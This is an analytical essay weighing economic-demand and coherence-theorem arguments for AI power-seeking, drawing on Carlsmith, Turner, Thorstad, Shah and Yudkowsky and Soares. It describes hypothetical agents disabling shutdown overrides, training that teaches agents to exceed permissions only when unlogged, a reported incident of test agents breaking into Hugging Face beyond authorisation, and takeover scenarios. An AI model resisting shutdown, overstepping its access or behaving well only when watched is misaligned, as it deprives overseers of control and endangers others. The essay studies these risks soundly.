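Customers have good reasons to buy agents that finish tasks. The argument for existential risk is about agents that take power nobody gave them, which hardly any customer wants. Demand therefore can't explain power-seeking the way it explains planning. If agents do seek power, it will be because power helps with the work people give them, or with some goal they picked up in training, and because nothing stops them.

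### The grid that favours town A

Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, A and B, but a flaw in its objectives makes it send electricity only to town A during certain storms. This misaligned behaviour may seriously harm town B, but the system isn't seeking power over anyone. It would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to work out better ways of supplying town A, or if it resisted engineers who tried to take it off the grid.

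Carlsmith thinks that advanced systems with the first kind of fault will tend to have the second kind too. Suppose an APS system sometimes misbehaves because it is planning, with an understanding of power, towards a flawed objective. Under his version of instrumental convergence, we should then expect by default that it would also seek power in unintended ways in some circumstances. Power is useful for achieving objectives almost by definition, and a strategically aware planner can notice this. For example, a grid system whose objective is to supply town A would do so more reliably if nobody could switch it off.

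These circumstances include everything physics allows, even situations the system will never meet, so the hypothesis could be true of a system that behaves well for its whole working life. Anyone who expects actual harm must also argue that the system will meet one of the bad situations.

Carlsmith calls the hypothesis an empirical claim, so it could turn out false. He can imagine a grid system that plans cleverly to favour town A but never considers plans that involve gaining power, or one whose criteria give such plans a very low score.

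He cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to use the blocks to shut themselves in a room, and the seekers learned to use a ramp to get in. The hiders then learned to fetch the ramp first and lock it in the room with them. They had no direct use for the ramp, but controlling it kept the seekers from using it.

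This shows that agents can learn to seize resources without being directly rewarded for it. It doesn't show that they would do so against their developers' wishes, because OpenAI wasn't trying to discourage the behaviour, whereas a company that sells agents would be.

### Weak and strong planning

Carlsmith's forecast depends on three conditions. We should expect a system to seek power in a given situation if:

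- it would be planning in pursuit of a flawed objective in that situation;
- power would in fact help it achieve that objective;
- the models it plans with put it in a position to recognise this.

Suppose engineers can override the grid system from a control room during a storm. The system is planning to keep town A supplied, it knows what the override does, and disabling the override would help it carry out its plan. Carlsmith predicts that the system will try to disable the override.

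But suppose the system plans by comparing ten thousand ways of switching the power lines and choosing the best one for town A. It has information about the engineers because it schedules repairs around their shifts. All three conditions seem to hold, yet the system will never disable the override, because that isn't one of the options it compares.

Carlsmith raises this worry himself. He tried to define planning and strategic awareness so that the forecast would follow, but he thinks people may slide between weaker and stronger versions of these concepts as they reason.

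The worry is especially serious for an argument that starts from demand. Customers will clearly pay for planning in the weak sense, because almost any useful agent compares some options by their expected results. But the danger comes from planning in the strong sense, where a system searches widely for anything that would help, including things nobody thought to list or forbid. Demand for weak planners doesn't show that anyone will build strong ones.

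Customers do want some of the stronger kind of goal-directedness. A freight firm would want its agent to consider rail when a road is closed, even if nobody mentioned trains. But it wouldn't want the agent to consider blackmailing a customs officer, even if that might also get the goods delivered. If Grace is right that demand favours systems that are only partly goal-directed, step 4 of the economic argument can be true while step 5 fails.

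### Ordering one coffee

In a familiar thought experiment, someone asks a very powerful AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and the AI seizes every computer it can reach for the calculation. Pursuing even this harmless-sounding goal without limit would be catastrophic.

When a commenter on *AGI safety from first principles* raised this example, Ngo replied that the example doesn't address what it means to give an AI a goal. Suppose developers reward a system whenever it solves a maths problem, and during training it can solve the problems only by thinking about them. It may learn the goal of solving them by any means possible, which would give it a reason to seize computers, or the goal of solving them by thinking, which would not.

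Ngo uses the example of ordering coffee. A person could order ten cups instead of one to slightly raise the chance that at least one arrives, but Ngo thinks that many people wouldn't do it even if money were no concern. They think of their goal as getting a coffee, and it never occurs to them to maximize the probability of getting it. Similarly, someone who wants to put a cup on a table will give up if they must first bring about world peace. Ngo attributes this to how thinking works rather than to good values. An ordinary goal comes with a sense of which cup, table and actions are relevant, and people notice when they have gone far outside that context.

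Some people have goals without such limits, and Ngo accepted that an AI could too. But he tentatively thought limited goals were more natural for a task like managing a particular factory or solving a particular maths problem.

Another commenter illustrated the difference by comparing a system that tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis by thinking with one that first converts the galaxy into a supercomputer. The commenter suggested that both have the same goal and that the second has more agency because it considers larger and more varied plans. If so, customers who pay for better planners are paying to get closer to the second system. Ngo's description seems better, because a person can be an excellent planner and still order one coffee. But if an AI's sense of context is what limits its plans, the limit is only as reliable as that sense, and developers have no simple way to check where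 the AI thinks the context ends.

### Jobs that last for years

A short job leaves an agent little time to acquire power and use it. Suppose an agent could spend 30 days acquiring extra computers and then work twice as fast. A job that would normally take 20 days would then take 40, while one that would normally take 365 days would take about 213. Acquiring the computers saves time only if the job would normally take more than 60 days.

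For this reason, Carlsmith considers short-term objectives a promising safeguard, but he warns that the safe length of time can change. If the same agent could get the computers in one day, even the 20-day job would take only 11 days.

He also expects customers to want agents with longer-term objectives, because people and institutions want to run factories, manage scientific programmes and win political campaigns. Short-term systems could do parts of this work while people made the long-term decisions, but he expects competition to push towards automating those decisions too.

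Carlsmith was more guarded about how far this demand goes in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025). He saw no strong argument that caring about the unlimited future would make an AI commercially useful. Many of the tasks people want done are too short for large-scale power to be worth acquiring, even for a very capable agent. Others last for years, such as helping a company grow over the next five years or managing someone's retirement savings. An AI could also acquire a longer horizon by accident. For example, an AI trained to be harmless might interpret this as a duty to reduce harm in the distant future.

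Money and influence can easily be useful within five years. Demand therefore gives developers a reason to build some agents that would benefit from power, though it doesn't give those agents a reason to want power forever. For example, an agent managing a pension may care a great deal about the next thirty years without caring about the year after the client dies.

The owner of a long-term agent may also want it to acquire certain kinds of power. Carlsmith points out that an AI running a company can't be averse to all power-seeking, only to the unintended kinds. Its owners will want it to win market share, borrow cheaply and build useful relationships in government, but not to forge their signatures or hide money from them. An agent that avoided power altogether would be safer but would run the company badly, so its developers have to teach it which kinds of power-seeking its owners want.

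### Whether training can supply restraint

Training may well teach that distinction. Developers will penalise any unauthorised power-seeking they notice. Carlsmith accepts that this would select strongly against the visible behaviour, and perhaps against thinking about it.

He is less sure that the restraint would hold. A strategically aware agent understands what power could do for it and is good at finding plans, yet it would have to keep rejecting plans that involve seeking power, however useful they were. Training may produce this restraint easily, but to him it feels like "a delicate dance".

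Garfinkel offered Carlsmith a human parallel. People rarely consider murdering someone to get what they want, perhaps because their upbringing has taught them not to. Carlsmith answers that murder rarely serves people's goals, since most people object to it and have many other reasons to avoid it, so they lose very little by not considering it. He expects that people without such objections in a lawless place would consider it more often. An AI may be more like those people if power really would advance its objectives.

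Human behaviour doesn't clearly support either side. Most people aren't trying to take over anything, which might suggest that intelligent planners can be content with little. Carlsmith replies that people's modest ambitions depend partly on their circumstances. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because it takes enormous effort and is unlikely to succeed, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. An AI that could gain power as easily as picking up the cheque might behave quite differently from one for which gaining power was as hard as founding the company.

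Other critics say that humans like power because evolution rewarded them for it, and that AI will have a different history. They overlook the argument that power is useful whatever an agent's history. But Carlsmith sees a better point behind their objection, that no one was trying to prevent power-seeking as humans evolved, whereas AI developers would be. They may succeed if preventing it isn't very hard.

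How well developers succeed will depend partly on what they can see. Suppose an agent exceeds its permissions in 1,000 training runs, and its developers catch and penalise 900 of them. This strongly discourages the behaviour. But if the agent can recognise something the other 100 runs share, such as a missing activity log, training also rewards it for exceeding its permissions when there is no log. The agent would then look restrained whenever anyone was checking.

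### Proofs that most goals favour power

Some researchers have tried to prove that power-seeking is the normal case. The best-known result is a theorem that Alexander Turner and his colleagues published in 2021. It concerns an agent that moves between states of a small artificial world and collects a reward in each. As Thorstad explains it, the power of a state s is

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)].

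V(s) is the most total reward the agent can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. Subtracting R(s) leaves only the reward still to come. The agent values each step's reward at γ times that of the step before, where γ is between 0 and 1. E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have.

Suppose an agent that stays on can move to either of two places, A or B, and remain there forever, while an agent that shuts down stays off forever. The three outcomes are worth 1, 2 and 3 per step, but we don't know which is worth what. The agent that stays on gets the better of A and B, which is worth about 2.67 on average, and this average is the power of being on. Shutdown is worth 2 on average, and it is the best outcome in only two of the six ways to assign the values. Turner and his colleagues prove more generally that, in a precise sense, most ways of assigning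 rewards favour keeping options open, and shutting down closes nearly all of them. They conjecture that agents with such rewards would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) criticised this theorem and an earlier one. Thorstad's 2026 paper appears to be a reworked version of that paper. It repeats much of the earlier account of instrumental convergence almost word for word, but concentrates on the theorem by Turner and his colleagues and adds a criticism of the informal argument.

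One of Thorstad's objections is that the theorem doesn't show that an AI would try to disempower humanity. Avoiding shutdown matters if an AI is already trying to do that, but an AI may avoid shutdown without trying to disempower anyone. Power in the theorem also means only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. An agent that wants to save the whales has reason to seek this kind of power, and the theorem doesn't imply that it would harm anyone to get it.

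He also doubts that the threat would be hard to remove. Suppose developers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large group of states where the agent does nothing but count sheep, and which it can move between freely but never leave. If Dreamland has 98 states and the rest of the world has two, then 98% of the ways of assigning the rewards make a state in Dreamland the best. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents would go there and stay. If a sensible agent would instead value the dream states alike because they are so similar, then the number of states an option leads to is a poor guide to what an agent will choose, and the argument that agents would avoid shutdown depended on that number.

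Thorstad's best objection is that real agents don't get their values at random. He imagines that he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. There are 24 ways to rank these four outcomes, and a crime ranks first in 18 of them. But he didn't have a 75% chance of becoming a criminal, because his upbringing made some values much more likely than others. An AI's training will also make some values much more likely than others.

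Thorstad complains in the 2024 paper that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the agents. The argument from demand has an advantage here because it can draw on quite a lot of information about them. Designers want a product that works and that customers will keep, which makes most of the shuffled values very unlikely. But some designers also want agents that accumulate money for years, a goal that a random shuffle gives no special reason to expect.

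### How misaligned an agent would have to be

Thorstad's criticism does not refute the modest claim that power would help with many goals. He thinks the informal argument for a more alarming claim fails because it treats misalignment as all or nothing. An AI that slightly overvalues green tea is misaligned, since nobody wanted it to have that preference, but it is no danger to humanity. A dangerous AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else so much that it would accept human disempowerment to get it.

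Thorstad argues that a modern language model is unlikely to take a badly worded goal literally, because it understands so much about morality. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test its drugs. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would do this if it were superintelligent and had that aim. It said it would not and explained why the plan would be wrong.

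This seems right about badly worded goals, but GPT-4o's answer is weak evidence about what an agent would do with real opportunities, since even a fraudster can explain why fraud is wrong. Carlsmith expects advanced AI to understand what people want, because doing so is part of being capable. He sees the difficulty as getting it to pursue what people want for its own sake.

The two writers have moved closer together on instrumental convergence. Carlsmith wrote in 2025 that he had left the idea "too amorphous" in some of his earlier work. He now argues that seeking power has to be the best option in the AI's own judgment, given everything it cares about, and not just something that part of its motivation favours.

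Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal about 10 million dollars. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, and she would have to spend the rest of her life on the run. Suppose keeping her job is worth 10 to her, getting away with the money is worth 30 and failing is worth −40. The lying and stealing would also trouble her conscience, which subtracts 8 whether or not she succeeds. The theft is then worth 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 40 − 8 = −13, so she keeps her job. She would steal if her chance of success were above about 83%. At 95%, for example, the theft would be worth 18.5. But if her conscience subtracted 25 instead of 8, even certain success would be worth only 5, and she would never steal.

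A developer can influence all these numbers. It can make theft harder, give the agent work it is content with, or train it to dislike deception. Carlsmith thinks writers on AI risk have focused too much on perfect motives and perfect security, when people mostly rely on an imperfect mixture of both. Societies, for example, prevent crime by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong.

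Carlsmith traces the older confidence that AIs would seek power to an assumption that the AI could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI would run little risk of failing, and if it objected to one route to power, it could probably find another it accepted. Even a mild preference for what it could do with the world over what it already has would then be enough to make it seek power. Carlsmith finds this situation disturbingly plausible if AI improves extremely fast, but thinks it may be avoidable because slightly weaker AIs would already exist and could help guard the strongest one. He is less hopeful about avoiding a world in which many AIs could together take over if enough of them chose to.

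He concludes that developers are already aiming for most of what makes an agent able to seek power, including planning, following through on plans and caring about results. He finds it "much less clear" whether such an agent would choose to seek power, even if it is superintelligent. This is a significant concession from the writer who made the economic case at greatest length, because demand mainly supports the claim he still thinks likely, that agents will have these traits.

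### Consistent preferences in language models

An agent that keeps changing its mind can't carry out a long plan to gain power. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested how consistent language models' preferences are. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models (18 open-source and 5 proprietary) two descriptions at a time and told each to choose one, answering only "A" or "B". They asked each question several times and swapped the order of the options, because a model may favour whichever comes first.

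To turn the choices into utilities, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which measures how much its utility fluctuates from one occasion to the next. The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If x averages 2, y averages 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better these predictions match a model's actual choices, the more its preferences resemble a single ranking.

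Larger models fitted better. They were more decisive, and their preferences less often formed cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, or the reverse. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three options, compared with less than 1% in the largest models.

So language models are unlike the victim of the money pump, at least in their stated preferences. But the experiment doesn't test Completeness in Thornley's sense. A model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't answer that it has no preference, and one that always picks the wedding album over the Fabergé egg may still have a preferential gap between them. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness only as a proxy for Completeness.

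Researchers also found cases in which models valued AIs above humans, which would be alarming in an agent that acted on it. But the models were only choosing between two sentences, and the choice had no consequences for them. The results make it more plausible that future agents will be consistent enough to pursue a plan, but they provide little evidence about whether such a plan would involve taking power.

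Consistency also affects how dangerous an agent's mistakes are. Suppose an agent sends 100 crates to Milan and 20 go astray. If they turn up in 20 different towns, the agent is unreliable, but if they all turn up at the same warehouse in Turin, it may be pursuing something its owner doesn't know about. A sustained attempt to gain power would have to follow a consistent pattern like the second, though scattered mistakes can also do a great deal of damage. The failure rate doesn't distinguish the two cases, so a drop in it is not by itself evidence that the remaining failures are harmless.

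### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI gave its agents a bounded task to test their hacking skills. During the test, the agents went beyond what anyone had authorised and broke into another company, Hugging Face.

On one reading, this is instrumental convergence on a small scale. The agents had a limited goal, recognised that access to somebody else's computers would help them achieve it, and took that access. Unlike Ngo's person with the cup, who gives up when the task leads somewhere absurd, these agents kept going when a test led them to break into a real company.

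On the other reading, the agents were doing what the test had encouraged. Breaking into computers is an ordinary way to do well in a test of hacking, so they may not have noticed that they had left the setting where it was appropriate. Their goal may also have lasted only as long as the test, like that of the hiders, who wanted the ramp only because it mattered to the game. On this reading, an agent booking freight might never think of breaking into anything.

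Both readings can be partly right. The incident is good evidence that giving an agent a bounded task doesn't limit it to bounded methods, and it should reduce confidence that a sense of context will be enough to restrain agents. It is much weaker evidence that agents want power for any larger purpose. It would be more worrying if agents kept such access after it stopped being useful for the test, or broke into other companies' computers while doing work unrelated to hacking.

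## What the argument loses and gains in force

The coherence argument and the economic argument both conclude that AI systems will pursue goals. The coherence argument, if it worked, would apply to every sufficiently capable mind, while the economic argument applies only to the systems people build given the techniques, customers and laws they happen to have.

### What each argument would establish

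In the older argument, Omohundro (2008) argued that a chess-playing robot would, unless its designers were very careful, resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, even though nobody had programmed it to do any of this. He based the analysis on von Neumann's mathematics and applied it to "any sufficiently advanced" AI, so the claim didn't depend on who built the robot or whether anyone wanted to buy it.

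The economic argument gives little reason to worry about a chess robot. People who want to play chess can buy an ordinary chess program, and they have no reason to pay for more.

A sound coherence argument would also imply that a system makes consistent trade-offs among its goals. Suppose a freight agent pays 100 euros to save an hour on one crate but refuses to pay 20 euros to save an hour on another, equally urgent crate. By doing the opposite, it would have saved the same amount of time and kept 80 euros. An agent that never wasted anything in this way would be willing to pay the same amount for an hour on any equally urgent crate, and would weigh everything else it cared about just as consistently. The argument wouldn't reveal what the agent cared about, but the agent would give no weight to anything its designers had forgotten to include and would sacrifice it for the smallest gain elsewhere.

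Some people say that getting an AI's goal slightly wrong would be disastrous. Shah thinks this would probably be true of a system that could maximise any function, if people tried to program in the one they cared about. *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* argues that there may be other systems for which it makes no sense to ask what happens if the utility function is slightly wrong. The economic argument leaves room for such systems, because customers will buy an agent that makes inconsistent trade-offs if it does the work they want.

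### What the economic argument gives up

If a theorem ruled out capable systems without goals, nobody could ever build one. The economic argument allows for such systems and claims only that there has been little demand for them. This difference does little to reduce the danger, because Carlsmith's argument requires only that some agents be dangerous, even if many harmless tools exist too. It matters more for the remedies, because if capable systems without goals are possible, people may be able to use them to guard against the agents.

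Coherence arguments never had the full necessity of a mathematical proof. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley points out that mathematicians can prove a theorem without making substantive assumptions, whereas money-pump arguments need assumptions that may well be false. AI safety writers also needed to claim that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy the axioms, a prediction that would need its own evidence even if every proof were perfect.

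The economic argument also depends on what designers choose to do. A coherence theorem would hold even for a company with no competitors, a charity, or a country that had banned AI agents, but demand for agents can change in all these cases.

A less obvious loss is the reason to expect agency to grow with capability. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky considers a machine that makes circular choices only because avoiding them would take too much computation. People wouldn't notice the circularity either, so it may make sense for them to treat the machine as having consistent preferences. The more capable it is than they are, the fewer flaws they will be able to find.

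Economic demand, unlike the pressure described by coherence arguments, does not inherently make AI systems more agentic as they become more intelligent. Once an agent reroutes crates reliably, a freight firm may prefer a cheaper agent to one that pursues its goals more persistently. Agency could then stop increasing while intelligence continued to improve. This is less likely in war or finance, where people may want stronger agents to defend themselves against other people's agents.

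### If agency is a choice

Shah saw that the economic and coherence arguments have different practical implications. If goal-directed AI is only the likely default and tends to cause catastrophes, researchers can look for other designs that do the same tasks, or try to persuade their colleagues not to build agents. If a theorem made goals unavoidable, neither effort would help, and people could only try to give the AI the right goals or decide not to build it.

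Shah suggested one alternative, a system that takes orders in ordinary language and interprets them with common sense. Suppose its owner tells it to send a crate to Milan, then changes the destination to Turin. A system whose only goal was to carry out the first order would have a reason to prevent the change. Shah's system would accept it, because common sense includes knowing that people want to be able to change their minds. He claimed only that nobody yet knew enough to rule out such a system, not that he knew how to build one.

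A commenter on *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* was about equally pessimistic about goal-directed and non-goal-directed approaches. The commenter argued that goal-directed agents are economically efficient by default, whereas designers of an alternative have to make it both efficient and safe, and competition may push them back towards something like an agent. The commenter also worried that designs that keep people in charge would inherit human weaknesses, such as vulnerability to manipulation. Shah agreed that the efficiency point was significant but remained more optimistic about the alternatives.

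Shah later rejected the stronger view that researchers should give up on goal-directed AI altogether. When a reviewer attributed this view to him, he replied that he certainly didn't hold it any more and doubted he ever had. He had come to think it more likely that reinforcement learning with large neural networks would produce very powerful AI, which made goal-directed systems seem more likely too. He now wanted researchers to study how to make such systems safe while still looking for alternatives.

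Shah still thought competition left people some choice. He suggested varying how often people give an AI new instructions. Suppose each instruction takes a minute to give. Over an eight-hour day, one person could give a single system 480 instructions, or give 480 systems one instruction each. A firm that chose closer supervision would need 480 times as many supervisors, so it would probably lose customers to a less careful rival. Shah also thought better tools could help people give more useful feedback, and laws could reduce the competition. A law that set a minimum level of supervision for every firm would remove the less careful rival's advantage.

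This seems to me the most important practical difference between the two arguments, though changing the outcome would require persuading or regulating most of the developers who can build dangerous agents.

### What the economic argument gains

The economic argument is easier to test than the claim that sufficiently advanced agents look coherent. The economic argument would be much weaker, for example, if planners turned out to be no better than simple scripts at the work people pay for. But if someone finds an exploitable flaw in a system, a defender of the coherence claim can reply that the system isn't advanced enough yet.

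Researchers can also learn about the economic argument by studying real products. They can measure how much of a job an agent finishes, how far ahead it plans, what it costs, and whether it stops when told to. They can do this without deciding which ideal set of preferences the agent most resembles.

The argument also doesn't depend on coherence theorems being relevant to AI. Someone who accepts both Shah's and Thornley's objections can still accept all six of Carlsmith's premises. A single capable system without goals would refute the claim that all capable systems have goals, but it wouldn't show that developers have no incentive to build agents.

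### Whether the change was an ad hoc rescue

When people change their argument but keep their conclusion, it's reasonable to suspect that the conclusion came first. A change is ad hoc if people make it only to escape an objection and it leads to no new predictions.

The economic argument predates Shah's 2018 post on coherence arguments, so it was not invented as a reply. Branwen published it in 2016, and Bostrom had raised a similar worry about incentives in 2014. But Carlsmith did write partly in response to such criticism. He names Shah's work among the objections and new ways of framing the problem that he wanted to take into account.

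Carlsmith also reports that several people, including Garfinkel and at one time Ngo, had suggested that the arguments for AI risk had shifted. He sees some of this in places, but thinks the main worry stayed the same, namely that advanced agents would be very powerful and, if their objectives were problematic, might have incentives to disempower humans. This fairly describes what the two arguments share, but omits the reason to expect agents in the first place, which did change.

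A better test is whether the economic argument implied a prediction that could have failed. Its main statements date from between 2016 and 2021, before companies widely sold agents based on language models. Anyone who accepted it then should have expected developers to turn systems that answer questions into systems that act, and customers to pay for them. Companies did later give language models tools and tasks, and large firms began to buy the resulting agents. The prediction could have failed, for example, if customers had been satisfied with chatbots or if insurers had refused to cover software that spends money.

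This success counts only modestly in the argument's favor. Carlsmith's forecast ran to 2070, so it had decades to come true. Software companies have always tried to automate more of their customers' work, so someone with no opinion about AI risk might have made the same prediction. Sales can't show whether these agents will seek power, which is the more distinctive prediction.

### How the older idea returns

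Carlsmith's argument about by-products partly restores the link between capability and goals. It draws on Yudkowsky's comparison with evolution, but Yudkowsky suggests only that choosing actions for their outcomes may "to some extent" be the default result of "optimizing anything hard enough".

Unlike a coherence theorem, this is a claim about what a search process, such as evolution or training, tends to find. The claim could be true even if nobody had ever proved anything about expected utility.

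Unlike a theorem, his suggestion also allows exceptions. Evolution has selected bacteria for reproduction for billions of years, and they are extremely good at it, but as far as anyone knows they don't plan. This doesn't refute a claim about what tends to happen, but it suggests that strong selection produces planning only if planning is a net benefit in the organism's circumstances. Researchers can investigate when it is a net benefit in AI training by looking for signs of planning in networks that developers trained for other purposes.

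If Yudkowsky is right, people have less choice about agency than the economic argument suggests. Even if customers rejected agents, the law banned selling them, and companies trained AI only to forecast sales, heavy optimisation might still produce a forecaster that plans. To prevent this, regulators would have to limit or inspect the training itself.

Carlsmith puts more weight on the usefulness of agency than on the chance that it arises as a by-product, so his economic argument stays mostly separate from the older idea. But an argument that relies heavily on by-products is no longer based mainly on demand.

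### What Yudkowsky and Soares rest their case on

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expresses near-certainty about the result of building superintelligent AI. In *The Problem* (2025), the research leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) put the chance of extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response soon. Economic demand for AI agents could hardly justify so much confidence by itself, since it doesn't determine what goals the agents would have.

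In *Resources for Chapter 3*, one of the book's online supplements, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI wants something if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting to changes. It needn't have feelings. One reviewer rejects the word "want" in the title of a review, *Computers Don't Want* (2025), but recognises that Yudkowsky and Soares argue only that people can reason about AI as though it had wants.

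MIRI accepts that goal-oriented behaviour is useful and that leading companies are trying to produce it. But it says there is a "deeper reason" to expect such behaviour, which is that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. The chess program Stockfish, for example, changes its plans whenever its opponent interferes but never stops trying to win. MIRI argues that an AI needs both this flexibility and this persistence to finish a long project despite surprises. It notes that people who say ChatGPT doesn't seem goal-oriented also tend to say it's bad at large engineering projects, and it thinks the two observations are connected. As further evidence, it says that OpenAI's o1, which does more long-term planning than earlier language models, also acts more tenaciously.

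If this is right, developers build systems that can finish long projects because there is demand for them, and the systems pursue goals because of the nature of those projects. They would do so even if neither the developers nor their customers wanted them to. MIRI's argument therefore recovers much of the necessity that the economic argument gives up, without relying on a coherence theorem.

The claim is plausible but proves less than it may seem to. Suppose an AI has to spend five years building a bridge. It must keep working despite strikes and floods, so it has a goal in MIRI's sense. MIRI adds that a human who gets in the AI's way is an obstacle just as a wall is. That would be true if the AI's goal were simply to get the bridge built. But if its goal is to build the bridge for as long as the town wants one, an order from the town to stop isn't an obstacle, because it changes what the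 goal requires. Training might fail to produce the second goal, but the length of the project doesn't rule it out.

Yudkowsky and Soares give another reason in *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*. They argue that the abilities an AI uses to save merchants money by cutting an unnecessary middleman out of a delivery network would also let it notice that its human overseers were slowing it down and find a way around them. They compare training it not to do this to training it to believe that the Earth is flat. As it became more intelligent, it would keep finding evidence against the false belief in ships, shadows and planets, and it would likewise keep discovering that avoiding its overseers works.

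The comparison between a desire not to deceive one's overseers and a belief that the Earth is flat is weak because only the belief conflicts with the facts. An AI could know that deception would work and still not want to deceive anyone. To abandon that restraint, it would also need a goal that mattered more to it than honesty. Its intelligence would help it spot opportunities to deceive, but wouldn't supply that goal.

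Demand plays a larger part in the explanation of why developers won't simply build passive AIs. *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* says that some AIs have acted a little lazily and that their developers retrained them to push harder. It argues that harder tasks, such as developing medical cures, will require more initiative, so developers will train for more of it. The book applies this idea to a fictional AI called Sable. *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?* explains that Sable's training leaves it with a tendency to pursue knowledge and never waste a scarce resource. Both habits are useful on a maths problem, and Sable also brings them to situations its developers didn't have in mind.

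They also argue that developers can't reliably give an AI any particular temperament. One of their examples is Grok, the xAI chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler" after the company told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. This is good evidence that developers can't always predict how a model will respond to an instruction. It is weaker evidence about what developers could achieve with training, because xAI had changed the model's instructions.

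So Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs will want things mainly because being effective requires it and training for effectiveness produces it. They acknowledge that this doesn't establish that AIs will have strange or harmful objectives, and argue for that separately. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* responds to that separate argument. He agrees that training might produce a tangle of inhuman drives that become catastrophic in new situations, and he thinks the concern has "real force", but he finds it less worrying than Yudkowsky does.

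A near-certain forecast also depends on developers failing to correct the problem in time. In the comments on *The Problem*, one critic argued that MIRI was implicitly relying on very rapid progress. The critic thought a takeover would be considerably less likely if AIs about as good as human professionals existed for several years before much more powerful ones, because people could use the earlier AIs for safety research.

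Yudkowsky replied that slow progress wouldn't remove the main difficulty. He compared developers to someone raising a dragon, who can learn a great deal while it is small but will eventually have to trust those lessons with a dragon that can burn down the city, whether it grows up in a day or a decade. He suggested that if 24 things change as the AI becomes dangerous, developers might observe early versions of 12 and foresee another 6, but the remaining 6 would still surprise them.

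The critic accepted that some risk would remain but denied that this made failure likely. A machine that works in America usually works in Australia too, so to predict failure one has to know which changes in conditions matter. The critic seems right about this. Yudkowsky's best candidate is the AI becoming strong enough to take over, since it may behave well only while it is too weak to do so. But an AI would behave this way only if it already had a goal that made taking over worthwhile, and economic demand gives little reason to expect such a goal.

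## How much probability is lost

In 2021 Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a probability. Changing one of these probabilities and recalculating the total gives a rough idea of how much the argument loses when it relies on demand for agents instead of a theorem.

The numbers are historical, and Carlsmith called them unstable and subjective when he gave them. They are still useful for comparing the premises with one another.

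### Carlsmith's figures

Carlsmith thought it 65% likely that APS systems would become possible and affordable by 2070. If they did, he gave an 80% chance to strong incentives to build them. He gave 40% to safe systems being much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive, and 65% to some deployed systems seeking power and doing about a trillion dollars of damage. He then gave 40% to this growing until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power, and 95% to that being an existential catastrophe. Each figure assumes that the earlier premises are true, so the chance of all six is their product:

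0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

He has 20% doubt about incentives mainly because he worries that collections of specialised systems, or neural networks that don't plan, could do even the work that seems to require planning. If premise 2 is false, such systems do nearly all the work.

Carlsmith said in an exchange with Nate Soares, published as *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, that the systems he has in mind are "sphexish", after a wasp known for repeating a fixed routine. They plan so rigidly, or within such a narrow field, that a chance to gain power wouldn't change what they do. Carlsmith would instead count an obedient AI butler as an APS system, because it makes plans for its employer and understands the world it makes them in. Customers who want only obedient agents therefore still create the kind of incentives premise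 2 describes.

When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. Such a wide range is unsurprising because small changes compound. Lowering each of the six figures by a fifth reduces the total from 5.1% to 1.3%.

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He has since moved from Open Philanthropy to the AI company Anthropic, a move he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). At that time he still put the chance that frontier AI would destroy or disempower humanity in double digits. That fits the 2022 revision but is too vague to show whether he had raised his estimate again.

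### Whether agents get built

A coherence theorem would most directly support premise 2. If it made that premise certain, Carlsmith's other figures would give a total probability of 6.4%. If the chance of strong incentives were only 50%, the total would be 3.2%.

A reader who is unsure about the coherence argument can combine it with the economic one. Let c be the probability that the coherence argument succeeds, and let e be the probability that people build agents for economic reasons if it fails. If success guarantees that people build agents, the chance that they build them is

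P = c + (1 − c)e.

The economic argument matters only in the cases where the coherence argument fails, which is why (1 − c) multiplies e. Using Carlsmith's 80% for e gives:

| Chance that the coherence argument succeeds (c) | Chance that agents get built (P) | Chance of all six premises |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10% | 82% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 90% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 98% | 6.3% |

Someone who drops from 90% to 10% confidence in the coherence argument after reading Shah and Thornley lowers the total probability by about one percentage point, because economic demand would probably produce agents even if the argument fails.

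The change is much larger for someone who doubts the economic argument. If e is 20%, a fall in c from 90% to 10% lowers P from 92% to 28%, and the total from 5.9% to 1.8%. The probability lost by giving up the theorem therefore depends mostly on how good the reader thinks the economic argument is.

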